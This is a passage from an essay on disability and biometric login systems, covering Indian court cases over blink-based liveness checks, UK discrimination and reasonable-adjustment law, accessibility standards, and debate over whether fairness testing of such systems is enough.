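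That hearing concerned Aadhaar rather than banks' own liveness checks, and it does not show whether people who cannot blink can now open accounts. Other disputes remained open that year. In August, Bakshi (2026), in *NEET-UG : Supreme Court To Hear Plea Seeking Alternative Verification Methods*, reported that the court would consider whether a disabled candidate for the medical entrance exam could prove their identity another way.

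India's general accessibility rules were also late. The court ordered the government in November 2024 to write mandatory rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Tells Centre to Plug Gaps in Disability Accessibility Rules* (2026). Mohanty (2026) reported in *SC tells Centre to discuss disability act with experts* that, at the end of July 2026, the judges were still asking the government to consider suggestions from experts and litigants before finalising the rules. The 2025 judgment required companies to follow accessibility standards "as prescribed from time to time", so the delay also makes its directions harder to enforce.

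### Adjustments and similar treatment

The Indian petitioners wanted companies to treat them differently from other users, because the same treatment meant having to blink. *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* (Binns and Kirkham, 2021) argues that disability needs a different approach to fairness from race or sex for this kind of reason. It bases its analysis on UK law, which recognises two main types of discrimination for most protected characteristics.

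Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. An organisation can rarely justify it, and good intentions are no defence. Indirect discrimination arises when a rule or practice, such as a blink test for all customers, applies to everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can defend such a practice by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but a bank would find it hard to show that the blink test is proportionate if a passive check stopped as many attacks.

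A person claiming indirect discrimination does not have to explain why the practice disadvantages the group. They can use statistics to show that it does, but do not have to, so a tester's figures could strengthen a customer's claim but are not needed to bring one.

Disability law adds a duty to make reasonable adjustments, also called reasonable accommodation. India's 2016 disability act defines these as changes that let disabled people exercise their rights equally with others "without imposing a disproportionate or undue burden". Such a duty can require a different prompt for a disabled customer, so giving everyone the same blink prompt can be unlawful.

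This is compatible with individual fairness if the tester compares what people achieve rather than what the system asks them to do. But the measured outcome should include time and independence, because a tester who looks only at whether people eventually get in will miss large differences between them. Suppose one customer has a 98% chance of logging in by face within a minute, and another has a 97% chance of getting in, but only by visiting a branch with a helper. Their chances differ by only one percentage point. If the tester counts only successes within five minutes and without help, the first customer still has a 98% chance and the second has none.

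A company can still meet its legal duty without satisfying the fairness rule, or the reverse. The law requires only what is reasonable, so a small company might lawfully leave a gap that breaks the rule. A system that serves everyone equally badly could satisfy the rule but lack an adjustment that the law requires.

Binns and Kirkham also identify a conflict between equality law, which may in practice require a system to take someone's disability into account, and data protection law, which restricts the use of that information in automated decisions. Letting any customer choose another prompt avoids much of this conflict. They add that equality law often goes unenforced because individuals have to bring claims themselves and risk the costs. In India, people had to petition the country's highest court to challenge a prompt that no regulator had asked for.

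Accessibility standards limit how far a product can rely on biometrics. The 2021 version of the European standard EN 301 549 does not allow a particular biological characteristic to be the only means of identifying users. The US standards under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, revised in 2017, do not allow biometrics to be the only means unless the product offers at least two options that use different characteristics. A product that offers a choice of face or fingerprint would satisfy both standards but still lock out someone who can use neither. In the British trial, a few disabled volunteers could not enrol on any of three biometrics. A PIN or a human agent is therefore a safer second option than another biometric sensor.

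NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines include a non-biometric way to prove identity at the middle of their three assurance levels. An organisation that adopts it should measure how many users complete it, how long they take and whether they need help, as it would for any other route.

### Whether to use biometrics at all

If a bank drops face login, nobody can fail at the camera, the liveness check or the matcher, and the bank no longer holds face data that could leak. But thieves can steal PINs by watching or tricking people, and people with dementia or a learning disability may forget their PINs. Some people with limited dexterity also find face login easier than typing, so keeping it as one option among several will often serve disabled customers better than removing it. The bank can test this by comparing lockouts and account thefts among similar customers with and without the face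 option.

The case for not using biometrics is stronger when the purpose is in doubt. Bennett and Keyes made this argument in *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019), where one example is software that diagnoses autism from images. Clinicians have tended to miss autism in girls, so a fairness test might check whether the software misses girls more often than boys, and the developer might then close the gap. Bennett and Keyes object that this leaves the power of medical gatekeepers in place and may reinforce it. The test does not cover who decides what counts as autism, whether the person can refuse or contest the diagnosis, or what others will do to them because of it. A diagnosis can bring support, but also unwanted treatment and closer control.

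In its strongest form, Bennett and Keyes's argument is that better fairness results can make an unjust system harder to oppose. A school could answer complaints about attention-monitoring software by showing that it is equally accurate for pupils with and without facial paralysis. Pupils who object to being watched would be no better off, and those whom the software used to misread would now be watched more effectively. The harm could grow even if every measure of group and individual fairness improved. Bennett and Keyes therefore want researchers to aim for justice, which includes asking who holds power, instead of treating fairness as enough.

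The main reply is that measurement exposes exclusion that institutions would otherwise overlook or deny. A company can dismiss one customer's complaint as user error, but it cannot easily do that when 18 of 20 people who cannot close their eyes fail its check. Disabled people's organisations can use such figures to oppose a system or improve it.

The Indian case supports this reply only in part. The petitioners won without presenting any error rates, because their own accounts established the barrier and the regulators did not dispute it. The judges had to guess at the scale of the wider problem, reasoning that private services were probably less accessible than government websites. Figures would be more useful now, because the court could use completion rates for blind people and for people who cannot blink to check each company's progress, instead of waiting for Jain to file another application.

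The reply also doesn't answer the objection about purpose, because testing whether a system fails people cannot show that anyone should use it. A school considering attention monitoring should first decide whether to use it at all, with disabled pupils and their parents taking part in the decision and free to refuse monitoring. If the school goes ahead, it should publish how many refuse and check that they are treated no worse for it.
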